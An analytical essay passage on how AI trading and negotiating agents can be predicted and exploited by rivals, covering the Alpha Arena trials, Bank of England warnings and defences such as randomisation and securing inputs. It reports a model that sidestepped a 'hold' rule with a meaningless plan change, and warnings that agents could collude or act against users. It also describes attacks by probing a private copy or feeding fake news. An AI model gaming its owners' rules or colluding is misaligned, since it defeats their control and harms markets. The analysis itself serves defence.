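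The prompts included each model's exit plans. In one example, Claude bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026 and planned to sell if the price fell to $106,361 or rose to $111,000. It kept to the plan through 443 consecutive decisions, until the price reached $111,000.

An outsider who knew the lower figure could in theory have pushed the price down to trigger the sale, as in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model. But the sale was worth only $66,000, and triggering it would have required a 1.5% fall in the price. If bitcoin's daily volatility was 3%, the square-root rule implies that causing such a fall would take about a quarter of a day's trading volume. Nof1's account, written before the contest ended on November 3, mentions counterparties "trying to outsmart" the models but doesn't describe any trader exploiting them. The positions were too small to test how a large public agent would fare.

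The trials were more useful for showing which habits came with a model. Claude rarely bet on falling prices, Qwen placed the largest bets, and Gemini traded most often. Nof1 found these differences consistent across early trials. But small changes in the prompt also changed the models' behaviour. When the prompt listed prices from newest to oldest, several models read them in the wrong order despite explicit notes about the ordering. A rival running the same model with a slightly different prompt could therefore predict an agent's trades badly.

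### Official warnings

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that autonomous trading models might "identify and exploit weaknesses in the trading strategies of other firms". The models might also learn that market crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. The committee was describing a possible future, since autonomous AI trading did not yet seem widespread.

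Officials have since concentrated on agents that act alike. In an April 2026 letter to Parliament, the Bank of England said it expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly". Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the Bank's tests would focus on herding, which could make a sell-off worse. In *Agents of change* (2026), Bank deputy governor Sarah Breeden described simulations with other central banks to find out which features of agents cause herding. She also said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research.

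*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported in November that Financial Policy Committee member Jonathan Hall had also warned that trading agents could collude and threaten the supply of liquidity. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) then called for strong access controls and monitoring, because recent incidents had shown that agents could act against their users' intentions.

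Human traders interviewed by St. Clair (2026) in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* expected to keep their jobs for a while, though they have a personal stake in the question. None of these officials or researchers tested whether the defences that large investors use would protect AI agents, so the claim that they would is an inference from the market evidence.

### When an agent could announce its plans

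An investor with no private information can sometimes save money by announcing an order, as the visible TWAPs on Hyperliquid suggest. An AI agent that keeps a pension fund at 60% stocks could also announce its orders, and using a public model might make the announcements easier to believe. If the fund published the agent's instructions and data, outsiders could run the model to check that it produces the announced order. They can't check a human manager's claim to have no private information in this way.

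The test would work only if the agent used the published instructions. An owner could also run ten agents and announce only the orders it wanted others to see. Someone independent would have to confirm which agent was trading and that its owner could not override it.

Announcing an order also works only if many potential sellers compete to fill it. An agent that buys machine parts may have only one suitable supplier. If the agent announces that it needs a part by Friday, the supplier has a reason to charge more.

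### Hiding the goal as well as the timing

A fund that randomises how it slices an order still has to buy the rest of it. Random choices by a language model have a similar weakness. Suppose 1,000 agents decide independently, each with a 70% chance of buying one share and a 30% chance of selling one. Together they will typically buy a net 370 to 430 shares, even though nobody can predict what a particular agent will do.

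In a negotiation, a buyer mainly needs to hide its limit, the highest price it will pay. Suppose a supplier runs the buyer's agent with many limits and finds that it usually opens at 80% of its limit. An opening offer of $8,000 then suggests a limit of $10,000. If the agent instead opens at a random point between 70% and 90%, the limit could be anywhere from about $8,900 to $11,400. The drawback is that the agent will sometimes open too high or lose a deal by opening too low.

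Making the whole model more random can also make it less accurate. When Begin and colleagues raised the setting that controls randomness from 0.7 to 1.5, the correlation between agents' errors fell from 0.65 to 0.21, but accuracy fell from 69.5% to 61.9%. Giving agents different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no clear loss of accuracy.

Some agents can hide what they will do next more easily than a fund can. A fund that needs one company's shares gains nothing by buying another's, but an agent for which any of five suppliers would do equally well can choose one at random. Its owner can also change its instructions between deals, which makes a rival's earlier observations less useful.

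### Who can read the instructions

ITG's secret trading desk could read clients' orders, so it did not need to detect them. A company that hosts an AI model may similarly have access to an agent's instructions, holdings and unfinished plans, as may the firms that supply the agent's software and data. The dark-pool cases show that some operators misused this kind of access, but they are not evidence that any AI company has done so.

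Funds reduce this risk by splitting orders among brokers. Splitting an agent's work among several AI companies may help less, because each company may need most of the instructions to do its part well. The agent's owner could insist on a contract that bans the company from sharing the instructions or using them for any other purpose. The HSBC case shows how much a client's protection can depend on such terms.

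An agent's owner can run an open model on its own computers, so no outside host sees its instructions. But rivals can download the same model and examine its internal calculations as well as its answers. If a model is available only through a company's service, outsiders can usually study only its answers, but the company can see what customers send. The choice depends on whether the owner is more worried about the host or its rivals.

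### Bait and false inputs

The traders who beat Timber Hill's pricing program had to experiment on it with real money. Someone who wants to provoke an AI agent can first test thousands of small trades or offers on a private copy, then use only those that work. Experiments with learned spoofing suggest that a program could do this search by itself.

A language model might detect a trick that a simple pricing rule would miss, but only if it has the right information. The models in Alpha Arena had no access to their earlier decisions, so they had little chance of detecting a trick that had worked on them before. An agent with a record of its past trades could look for repeated losses to the same pattern. The record would also make the agent harder to copy, because a rival would have to guess what the record contained.

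Written rules may not be enough protection. In one of Nof1's trials, a rule stopped a model from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. The model's private reasoning contained complaints about the rule, and it made a meaningless change to its plan, then went back to holding. A price limit in the software that sends orders is safer than an instruction to the model, because the model can't override it. But a rival that learns the limit can still push the price up to it, as sandwich bots do.

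Tampering with an agent's inputs is a different attack from provoking it with real trades. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested such tampering on agents trading at US share prices from a past month. One agent earned 11.6% with genuine news but only 5.3% when fed fake news. Making an agent less predictable does not protect it from false data, so its owner also has to secure the data.

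### Whether more exploiters would help

When anyone can run an AI model, many rivals may learn to predict it. The market evidence suggests that the agent's owner can be better off facing many such rivals than one with exclusive knowledge. In Yang and Zhu's model, the investor does slightly better against ten back-runners than against one. By the same reasoning, instructions that leak to one rival may do more harm than instructions that everybody can read. The owner of an AI agent can also replace leaked instructions.

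Competition among those who can predict an agent helps the agent only if they can offer it a better price. Sellers on an exchange can do this, but sandwich bots can't. In a private negotiation, even if a hundred suppliers can predict the agent, it benefits from their competition only if it can easily switch between them.

The rivals may also not act independently. If they all use the same model to predict an agent, they may buy ahead of it at the same moment and then all try to sell at once. They might even learn not to compete. Jafree and colleagues cite research by Colliard, Foucault and Lovo in which market-making programs learned to charge more than competitive prices. An agent's owner would then face many rivals without getting the better prices that competition normally brings.
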